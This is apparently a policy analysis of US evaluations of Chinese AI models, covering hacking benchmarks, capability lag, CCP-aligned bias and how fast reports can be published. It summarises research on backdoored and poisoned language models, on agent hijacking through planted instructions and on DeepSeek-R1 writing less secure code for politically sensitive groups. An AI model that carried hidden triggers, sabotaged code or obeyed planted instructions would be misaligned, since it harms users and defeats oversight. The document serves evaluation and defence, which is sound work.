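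One success in ten is also an imprecise measurement. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable tool. At a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts would give him about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, though against a real company the failed attempts might alert someone.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in a joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI two weeks later. Neither publication explains the difference. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second is about as precise, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty, so the setup probably changed. For the first score, CAISI used its own version of the benchmark, allowed 300 messages per task and turned on a setting called AutoNudge. CAISI and UK AISI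 didn't publish the equivalent settings for the joint test.

The difference affects the comparison between K3 and GLM-5.2. K3 leads by about 8 points in the joint assessment, but by almost 11 if GLM-5.2's score comes from the earlier report.

### No published test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

CAISI does not appear to have published another evaluation of a Chinese model between July and late November 2026. On 24 November, NIST's page for the centre still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its latest news item, but this is weak evidence because the page omitted the Kimi K3 assessment.

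The most obvious model to test is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in late October, promising to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot says it deliberately made the model worse at hacking. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity data from parts of training but kept general programming tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a comparable version without these measures scored 90.5%.

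Even if these figures are right, the reduction is modest. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3, and nobody had independently verified the results, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out. A skilled attacker might also undo some of the reduction by training the downloaded model further on hacking.

CAISI could run ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" on K3.1 Pro, compare the results with K3's, and then retrain a copy on hacking tasks to see how quickly the missing skill comes back. If restoring it takes a lot of work, other developers have a good reason to filter their training data too.

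### How many months behind?

Estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 ranged from about three months to nine:

| Source | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects |
| CAISI, July | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | GLM-5.2 |
| UK AISI, July | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber only |
| Mozilla, September | 3 to 6 months | Open-weight models in general |
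| Epoch AI, autumn | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |

The July figures for CAISI are based on the release dates of the American models it judged comparable. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* is the source of the Mozilla and Epoch AI figures. It also reported in November that the gap might grow to nine months because of tighter controls on chips and distillation.

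Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. V4 Pro would look level with GPT-5.5 on a test of competition mathematics, but far behind on a test of abstract puzzles. CAISI's mix includes private tests, on which V4 Pro did badly, so it tends to produce a longer lag than the public benchmarks that developers report.

Even within cyber, the measured gap depends on the type of task. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found GLM-5.2 comparable to American models released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier when it came out. UK AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It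 also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or is bad at long projects.

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model trailed by 3% in October, down from about 9% in May. The 3% figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench, and doesn't measure the lag in months. When the leading models all score above 80, one has little room to pull ahead, so a small difference in points could represent many months of work.

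A model's score or rank can also change without any change in the model. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points at its release in October. By late November, it had 47 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65. The firm had changed its method in between, which probably explains most of K3.1 Pro's drop. A Chinese model's rank also depends heavily on when the last American model came out. Kimi K3 was third on the index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because American companies had released new models.

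Another weakness of the lag in months is that it measures how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's current level, not how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 matched the American models of February, just before those jumps, so its lag was only four months even though the best American models were far ahead of it. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

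This helps explain why observers disagreed even about whether the gap was widening or narrowing. The Decoder reported in May that it was widening by CAISI's measure, while UK AISI found in July that it had narrowed in cyber since 2025. Both can be right, because CAISI and UK AISI tested different skills and different Chinese models. The government tests best fit a lag of four to seven months in hacking and six to eight months overall as of mid-2026. The figures for the autumn are less reliable, because no government has published a comparable test of the newer models.

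### Criticism of the conclusions

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement about the first evaluation went beyond its results. He said that DeepSeek trailed far behind and that this weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But a lower programming score does not make a model dangerous to rely on. The hijacking results do support a warning about those DeepSeek models, regardless of their programming scores. They are weak evidence about foreign models in general, as GLM-5.2 later showed.

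CAISI has also presented some results selectively, although it says it chose the V4 Pro benchmarks in advance. One of its charts shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported alongside CAISI's own, but includes only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. The chart therefore doesn't show that V4 Pro nearly matched the American models in mathematics. This doesn't affect the eight-month estimate, which uses all the benchmarks.

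A small study by SPAR, a research programme for people entering AI safety, compared developers' claims with independent results for 194 model-benchmark pairs. Developers tended to report higher scores than outsiders could reproduce, but the study did not support the idea that Chinese labs are uniquely untrustworthy. Officials should therefore discount American companies' own figures as well.

A different problem with the Kimi K3 assessment is that it doesn't name the "most cyber-capable" American models it compares K3 with (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Those models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while the highest score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier was 57.2%, from Mythos Preview. The later average must reflect newer models, a different setup or both. Without names, readers can't tell whether K3 trailed models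 that the public could use or ones that only a few selected organisations had. Security may be a good reason to withhold the names, but CAISI could at least publish the models' release dates and say who had access.

### Which decisions depend on the gap?

Remler, who wants to base policy on what Chinese models can do, also worries about how officials react to rankings. He thinks they become complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, but that a dangerous level of ability gives them something specific to prepare for.

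The Kimi K3 assessment supports him. Its main finding was that K3 performed "significantly below" the leading American models, but the same tests showed that K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, could sometimes break into a simulated company network without human help. The second finding matters more for a small hospital with old software and no security team, because the hospital is no safer from K3 if American models are better at breaking in.

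A decision to warn organisations about a model should therefore depend mainly on what the model can do to them. Similarly, a federal agency deciding whether to let a model read its email needs to know how often the model obeys planted instructions in the agency's own setup. Remler himself cites the finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey such instructions, but that could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%. An agency might reasonably reject a model in the first case and accept it in the second.

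Someone also has to set the thresholds. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments don't name a level of ability at which the government would act. One success in ten attempts against an undefended network might justify warning small companies, but it would hardly justify banning a model. Officials would do better to set these levels before the next test, while they don't yet know which company's model will cross them.

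A decision to restrict a model also requires comparing it with the next-best downloadable model, rather than with the American frontier. If criminals can already download GLM-5.2, blocking Kimi K3 prevents only the harm that K3 adds. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points on ExploitBench and completes six more steps in the network attack. These gaps are large enough to matter, but a restriction would do much less good if the next-best downloadable model were almost as capable as K3.

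The gap with American models matters most for planning. UK AISI treats it as the time defenders have to prepare before hacking skills found only in closed models become available to everyone. If a lag of four to seven months had held after April 2026, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November. CAISI's published tests stop in July, so they can't show whether one did. A company that needs a year to replace its old systems would have had to start well before any Chinese model reached that level.

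The gap between American and Chinese models helps officials judge export controls, and it also affects how far American companies can slow down for safety reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian attributes this more to fear of losing a race than to the capability figures, which consistently show Chinese models behind.

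The current estimates are too rough for Amodei's rule, although better ones still would not settle how much risk the US should accept. A country that slowed down by nine months when its real lead was three would fall six months behind. The published lags also describe past progress, so even an accurate one would not show how quickly Chinese developers could catch up during a slowdown. That depends on things the tests don't measure, such as how many chips the developers have and whether they can keep learning from American models.

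## Can testing reveal backdoors or political bias?

Testing can measure political bias reasonably well, because the bias shows up in ordinary answers, but it can't rule out a backdoor, because the tester may never enter the input that triggers it. CAISI's mission covers both, along with other covert malicious behaviour, such as an agent copying files to an outsider. Of these, CAISI has published scores only for political bias, and only for models released in 2025.

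| What to look for | How to test for it | How much a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Political influence | Ask about sensitive subjects in several languages and compare the answers with official narratives | A lot, for those subjects and languages |
| Covert malicious behaviour | Let an agent work in a simulated office and record every file it opens and message it sends | Something, though the model may recognise the test |
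| Backdoors | Repeat ordinary tasks with likely triggers added, and scan the weights | Little, unless the tester guessed the trigger |

### How CAISI measures political bias

The AI Action Plan called for testing whether Chinese models follow state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. For its first evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI asked each model 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Mandarin and English. Remler says the questions ranged from the Tiananmen Square massacre to obscure subjects such as China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s.

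CAISI then checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. A score of 25% means the model agreed, on average, with a quarter of the talking points CAISI checked for on each question. The scores reflect the model's weights, not a filter in DeepSeek's app.

This method probably misses some censorship. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen repeats no talking points, so it could score well. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, an overview of research on the subject, describes other unreliable answers from Chinese models, which disputed the premise of the question, left out key information or invented facts. Counting refusals, omissions and false claims separately would be more informative.

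### What CAISI found

| Model | CAISI test | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | September 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | September 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | September 2025 | 12% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | December 2025 | about 26% | 7% |

The American models in the first test scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. NIST's summary said that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. That figure is an average, and the results varied widely. In English, the original R1 echoed fewer than the American models did.

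Censorship and propaganda vary greatly with the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, but much less so in English and hardly at all in Spanish and Arabic. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they asked R1 1,200 questions in three versions. Propaganda was most common in simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, less common in traditional Chinese, and nearly absent in English.

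However, *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics. Their answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. These results may differ from CAISI's because the chatbots were finished products, to which the companies may have added filters, while CAISI tested the weights alone.

### Does the bias deepen with each new model?

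Remler claims in *Red Lines* that Chinese models become more aligned with CCP ideology with "each newer, better model". He repeated the claim in August 2026 in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, where he attributed it to CAISI and said it holds in Mandarin, English and other languages.

The published figures don't support this. Remler relies on the large jump in scores from R1 to R1-0528 but leaves V3.1 out when discussing the scores. V3.1 came out three months after R1-0528 and was more capable, yet it scored less than half as much in Chinese and less than a third as much in English.

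The December test doesn't support the claim either. Kimi K2 Thinking only matched R1-0528 in Chinese, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B scored about 14%. CAISI still described R1-0528, then six months old, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI had also expanded its questions and talking points since September, and it warned against directly comparing scores between the two reports.

There are no political scores to compare for 2026, because CAISI published none for DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI was about hacking. CAISI could make the comparison by running the same questions on every major Chinese model released since R1.

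### Estonia's findings

*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a chapter of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 annual report, covers subjects that a test about China could easily miss. DeepSeek described Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991 fairly neutrally, but its answers became more evasive as the questions approached the present. It avoided discussing a 2023 statement by China's ambassador to France that former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law. Western systems summarised the ambassador's remarks in detail, along with the Baltic states' reactions.

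When the service asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine, without mentioning China, about 80% of the answer was Chinese official talking points. DeepSeek gave a general account of the killings in Bucha but would not answer whether Russia had committed crimes there. One answer about the Donbas used "we" when giving the Chinese government's position.

These examples are individually convincing, but they don't show how common the problem is. The service doesn't say which version of DeepSeek it tested, how many questions it asked or how it chose the ones it published. It also quotes DeepSeek's description of its own guidelines, which is weak evidence because models often describe themselves inaccurately.

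The think tank CEPA cites two other European assessments, from the non-profit Policy Genome and a project funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Both also found content controls that reached well beyond Chinese domestic politics. A low score on CAISI's questions would therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats Ukraine or the Baltic states.

### Are American models biased too?

American models have their own slants, but CAISI's test can't detect most of them because it looks only for the CCP's narratives. Some American models also pick up those narratives. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A likely cause is that much of the Chinese text available for training comes from state media or has passed a censor.

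Other biases have nothing to do with China. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) notes that xAI's Grok insisted that its owner, Elon Musk, was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested several models on more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek was more hawkish than GPT-4o, but about as hawkish as Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama.

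None of these studies repeats CAISI's test with another government's talking points, so they can't show whether American models are as biased towards Washington as R1-0528 is towards Beijing. *Model Audit* comes closer to an even-handed test. It gives American and Chinese models the same 828 politically sensitive prompts about six countries, in English and Chinese, and AI judges decide which of each model's two answers is more favourable. But a model that was equally biased in both languages would look neutral.

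CAISI could write lists of talking points for several governments, including the American one, and grade every model against all of them. The results would be harder for Beijing to dismiss, and they would probably still show a difference between Chinese and American models, since Chinese law, unlike American law, requires political alignment.

### Does DeepSeek write worse code for Tibet?

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tested whether mentioning political subjects affects the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography, then varied one sentence of background that was irrelevant to the task. One version told the model that it was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

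CrowdStrike used 121 versions of this sentence and sent each combination of task and sentence five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. On a sample of 85 answers that a person also rated, the rating model was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time.

When prompts included no political or other background, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "up to 50%". R1's baseline was close to the 16% of a Western open-weight model.

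Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most dramatic result, because it gives no comparable rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other Tibetan organisations. His suspicion has some statistical support. Each of the 121 versions of the sentence produced 250 answers. Even if the true rate were 19% for every version, the worst would come out at around 25% by chance, so the Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems.

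CrowdStrike has better evidence than that one figure. It reports that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost never refused. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike was running the bare weights, so the refusals must have come from training.

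In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur group. The site worked but didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. A similar request for a football fan club produced a site with much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code. It favours emergent misalignment as the explanation, in which training a model on a narrow behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. R1 may have learned to treat "Uyghurs" as something bad while learning party-approved answers, and this may have affected the code it writes. A simpler possibility is that the judge was harsher on code that mentioned a persecuted group. CrowdStrike could check this by removing the political words before the judge sees the code.

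The experiment can't distinguish sabotage from a side effect of censorship, so it doesn't show that the CCP "will use any tool at its disposal" against the United States, as Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, said it did. Either explanation would give a Tibetan organisation good reason to avoid R1.

### Why a backdoor can escape testing

CrowdStrike could guess which triggers to test because Beijing's political sensitivities are well known. But someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester would think of. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are $10{,}000^4 = 10^{16}$ possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million per second would need more than 300 years to try them all.

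The tester may also trigger the backdoor without noticing it. If R1 writes vulnerable code 19% of the time anyway, one more security flaw looks like an ordinary mistake.

Even a large number of clean results can't rule out a backdoor. If a tester runs $n$ prompts and sees no malicious behaviour, the usual 95% upper limit on how often it happens is about $3/n$, or 0.03% for 10,000 prompts. But the limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. The test could miss a backdoor that responds to the name of one defence contractor, even if that backdoor activates on every prompt from the contractor's office.

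CAISI can still test the most plausible triggers. It could copy CrowdStrike's design by adding the names of federal agencies, weapons programmes and contractors to ordinary coding tasks, then checking whether the model's code changes. This test would be cheap, and it would catch a careless saboteur or an accidental effect like the one CrowdStrike described.

### Experiments with planted backdoors

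Researchers study backdoors by planting them in their own models. An early paper, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), trained an image classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it. The classifier handled signs without the sticker normally, so an ordinary accuracy test did not reveal the backdoor.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor. Training the models against attacks that provoked the behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

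An outsider could plant a backdoor in a model by putting malicious documents on the open internet, where developers get some of their training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 such documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. So even if CAISI found a backdoor in a Chinese model, it would still have to work out who put it there.

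Testers who have the weights can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches them for phrases that cause unusual internal activity. Testers don't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

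The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger produced a fixed response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The scanner also works less well when the harmful output varies, as it would if a model put a different flaw in each program it wrote. A state that knew about the method could design a backdoor to evade it.

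Hidden goals without a fixed trigger present a similar problem. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. CAISI's access to a Chinese open-weight model falls between these two levels, because it has the weights but not the training data.

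A tester who finds a working trigger has strong evidence of a backdoor, but a model that passes every available test may still have one. Remler writes that the presence of backdoors is measurable and could form part of a testing standard. Such a standard could require developers or hosts to run a scanner, but it should not certify that a model is free of backdoors.

### Has anyone found a backdoor in a Chinese model?

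CAISI's main published findings don't include a deliberate backdoor in any Chinese model. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment lists no backdoor test in its contents, so the lack of a reported backdoor in that model isn't evidence either way. Any classified findings would not appear in these reports.

Remler gives two reasons to look for a backdoor, though neither is evidence that one exists. He cites evidence of backdoors in equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, as a preview of what could happen with AI. He also notes that Chinese law requires companies to report security vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them publicly, which could give the intelligence services early knowledge of a model's weaknesses.

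In his most concrete example, the security firm Feroot found code in the login page of DeepSeek's website that linked to the infrastructure of China Mobile, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. This matters to people who use the website, but someone who downloads the weights never runs that code.

### Can users train the bias away?

Users can often reduce a model's political bias with further training but may not remove all of it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the CCP's "information guidance".

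The American company Perplexity had more success with R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it retrained to answer questions on censored subjects and released in February 2025. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version resisted censorship at full precision. Some of the party-aligned refusals came back in a compressed copy, so the retraining had apparently hidden the old behaviour without removing it.

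Bias can also pass from one model to another. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama, an American model from Meta, on R1's answers. It showed much the same political effects on code as R1, and often stronger ones. A buyer who wants to avoid R1's bias therefore needs to know which models supplied the training data as well as who built the original model.

It is less clear whether a company could train away the coding flaws, because CrowdStrike did not try. Planted backdoors can survive retraining. The one in *BadNets* still reduced accuracy after the researchers retrained the model for another task, and those in *Sleeper Agents* persisted through safety training. A company that retrains or compresses a Chinese model should repeat its tests on the exact version it plans to use, with its own name and its customers' names in the prompts.

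## How quickly can an evaluation be published, and what would it take?

CAISI could probably publish a useful first report on a Chinese model within three days of its release, if it prepared in advance and ran only quick tests. Its fastest report so far took seven days, and most have taken a month or more. More money would help, but the longest known delay came after CAISI had tested the model, while the Commerce Department was deciding what to do with the results.

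### The 72-hour proposal

Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. A major release could be a new family of models, such as Qwen3 after Qwen2, or a big upgrade, such as R1-0528 after DeepSeek-R1. Classified or confidential parts would go to US agencies, and to allies where appropriate, within 96 hours.

CAISI would run a standard set of tests, developed with the Defense, Energy and State Departments. The set would include at least the hijacking, jailbreaking and censorship tests from CAISI's 2025 reports. The Commerce Department would announce in advance which developers and models the tests would cover, including at least the seven companies that Remler names. A formal directive from the Commerce Secretary would make the deadline binding.

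With the advance list, officials can't quietly shelve an awkward result. If the department has promised a report on every major Qwen model, everyone can see when one is missing. A standard set of tests also makes it harder to choose the ones on which a Chinese model does badly. But developers can train for tests they know, so CAISI would have to keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

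The directive is the weakest part. It would bind CAISI's staff, but the Secretary could withdraw it or make exceptions, and Remler blames the department's own leaders for the worst delay. A deadline in an Act of Congress would be harder to ignore.

The reason to publish quickly is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the CCP, warns that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes the copies hard to trace. But the report's account of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, gives reason not to expect too much from publishing quickly. The House Intelligence Committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion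 programme to replace it.

### How long the reports have taken

Remler, who was leading AI diplomacy at the State Department when DeepSeek released R1, saw the longest delay himself. He writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the model within a week, but the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

CAISI published another evaluation after July 2026, on the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, although NIST's page for the centre did not list it in late November. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) date the evaluation to 17 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

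| Model | Release | Testing | Publication | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Within a week, according to Remler | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | No date given | 30 September 2025 | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | No date given | 30 September 2025 | 1 to 2 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
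| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 days at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Complete on 8 July | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Within the week | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 (announcement) | No date given | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |

Remler's account of R1 is one person's recollection, and it doesn't explain the whole eight months. The published report also covered two models that DeepSeek released in May and August, so CAISI must have done some of the testing later. But CAISI could have published the R1 results in February 2025, when many companies were deciding whether to use the model.

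He also complains that CAISI published each of the first three reports weeks or months after it had finished its tests. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May, so that wait was a few weeks at most.

The assessment itself took up most of the month between GLM-5.2's release and the publication of the evaluation. CAISI (2026) completed it 22 days after the release, and NIST published it nine days later. The document is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day it was published, so someone was still editing it that day.

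The report on Kimi K3 is the best precedent for fast publication, but it took more than twice as long as Remler's limit, even with two governments' institutes working on it. UK AISI and CAISI published only a selection of cyber tests and left out hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship, which Remler treats as the minimum. Tests for those three are quicker to run than a simulated network attack, so his deadline may still be realistic, but nobody has yet shown that it is.

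### What slows a report down

Computing power is the easiest problem to solve with money. GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The Nvidia H200, one of the chips that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a model that size needs at least six H200s.

With more chips, CAISI can run more tasks at the same time. On ExploitBench, for example, a model can send up to 300 messages per task. If each message took a minute, one task would take up to five hours. Running all 41 tasks one after another could take more than eight days, but running them together would take at most five hours if CAISI had enough chips.

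CAISI can write the software and reserve the servers in advance, but it can't test the setup until it has the model's weights.

The deadline would therefore need a clear starting point, and for an open-weight model the sensible one is when the weights become available. Moonshot released Kimi K3 eleven days before the date it had promised for the weights, and Z.ai planned to release the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after the model. If Z.ai kept to that plan, CAISI published its evaluation 34 days after the model's release but about 20 days after it could first download the weights. CAISI could use any gap between a model's release and the release of its weights to prepare.

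Staffing needs depend on what counts as a major release. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. That is about 150 a year, far too many to assess fully. Only nine of the 857 had a published safety result at or before launch, so without a government evaluation, users usually have no safety results to consult in the first few days.

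If each of Remler's seven developers made one major release a quarter, CAISI would have 28 models to test a year. If each assessment took 22 days, as GLM-5.2's did, it would need almost two full teams working all year. Releases also cluster. Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance and Alibaba released new models within a few weeks of each other around Lunar New Year 2026. Kimi K3 came out on a Thursday and GLM-5.3 on a Friday, so a 72-hour deadline would also require weekend work.

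Political clearance costs almost nothing, but it can take longer than everything else. Officials have good reasons to check a report before publication. Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, and a mistaken government warning could cost its shareholders a lot of money and embarrass Washington. Guidelines under the Information Quality Act of 2000 also require federal agencies to review information before they publish it.

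The Commerce Department could do much of this review before a model comes out by approving the tests, layout and standard wording. Reviewers would then only have to check the numbers. The department could also require each report to go out on time unless a named official stops it in writing. Security or diplomacy might sometimes justify a delay, but that official would be accountable for it.

### Which tests fit into three days?

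Tests of short, separate questions fit easily into three days. The cyber safeguards test has 30 requests, so trying each one plainly and with all 30 jailbreaks takes 930 prompts. The first censorship test had 190 questions in two languages, or 380 prompts. A model can answer these in a few hours, and another AI model can grade most of the answers. The 31 public hijacking attacks should fit too, as should many of the programming and hacking tasks if CAISI has enough servers to run them at the same time. Setting up the model and checking that the grades make sense would take most of the three days.

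Adaptive attacks take longer because the program has to try candidates one after another. CAISI can run several searches at once, but extra servers do less to speed up each search. CAISI could stop after a fixed number of attempts and publish the success rate, as long as it also reported that number.

Long agent tasks are also a poor fit for quick evaluations. In "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI and CAISI ran ten attempts with Kimi K3 within a week, and it succeeded once. If its true success rate is 10%, three attempts would all fail about 73% of the time ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$), so an early report based on three attempts would probably have said that K3 could not complete the attack.

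Biology is the hardest subject to test quickly. CAISI's existing safeguards test takes little time, but experts must check whether the answers are correct, and finding out whether they would help a beginner requires people to try the work, which can take months.

Preparing tests in advance can shorten some of this. Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of chemistry questions scored for accuracy, with CAISI and ran it on roughly 30 models before announcing it. FedScoop reports that models were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. CAISI could run the same questions on a new Chinese model soon after release. But a test can take more than a year to write, even if it takes only an afternoon to run. Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025, some 20 months before this first benchmark appeared.

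The 96-hour limit for classified results therefore suits sensitive details from the quick tests, such as the exact wording of an attack that worked. But one extra day is not enough for a serious study of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### How to avoid a false all-clear

A quick report could mislead readers. GLM-5.2, for example, did well on the quick tests of hijacking and malicious requests, and a company that saw only those results might have concluded that the model was safe. Its weaknesses, such as its willingness to build exploits, appeared only in the slower tests.

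A first report should therefore not give an overall rating such as "low risk". For each danger, it should say that CAISI found a problem, found none in a particular test, or has not tested for it yet. It should also state:

- which version of the model CAISI tested, on what date and with what settings
- how many attempts each result is based on
- that someone else may get more out of the model, and that anyone with the weights can remove its refusals
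- when the full report will come out.

UK AISI and CAISI did some of this for Kimi K3. They called their assessment preliminary and explained its limits. NIST updated the page on 12 August, which shows that a government can publish early and revise later.

A two-stage deadline would suit the evidence better than Remler's single one. CAISI could publish results from the quick tests within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days. The full report on GLM-5.2 took 31 days, so it would have missed the second deadline by one day.

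### What would it cost?

Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending, quotes the instruction that "up to $10,000,000" of NIST's AI funding should go through CAISI. CAISI was therefore not guaranteed the full $10 million. NIST (2026) puts the centre's budget at $11 million.

The administration asked for $28 million for 2027, even though it proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $844 million to $729 million. Remler has suggested one figure for testing Chinese models and another for the whole centre.

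| Annual amount | Source of the figure | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $11 million | NIST, for 2026 | Everything CAISI does now, including work with American developers |
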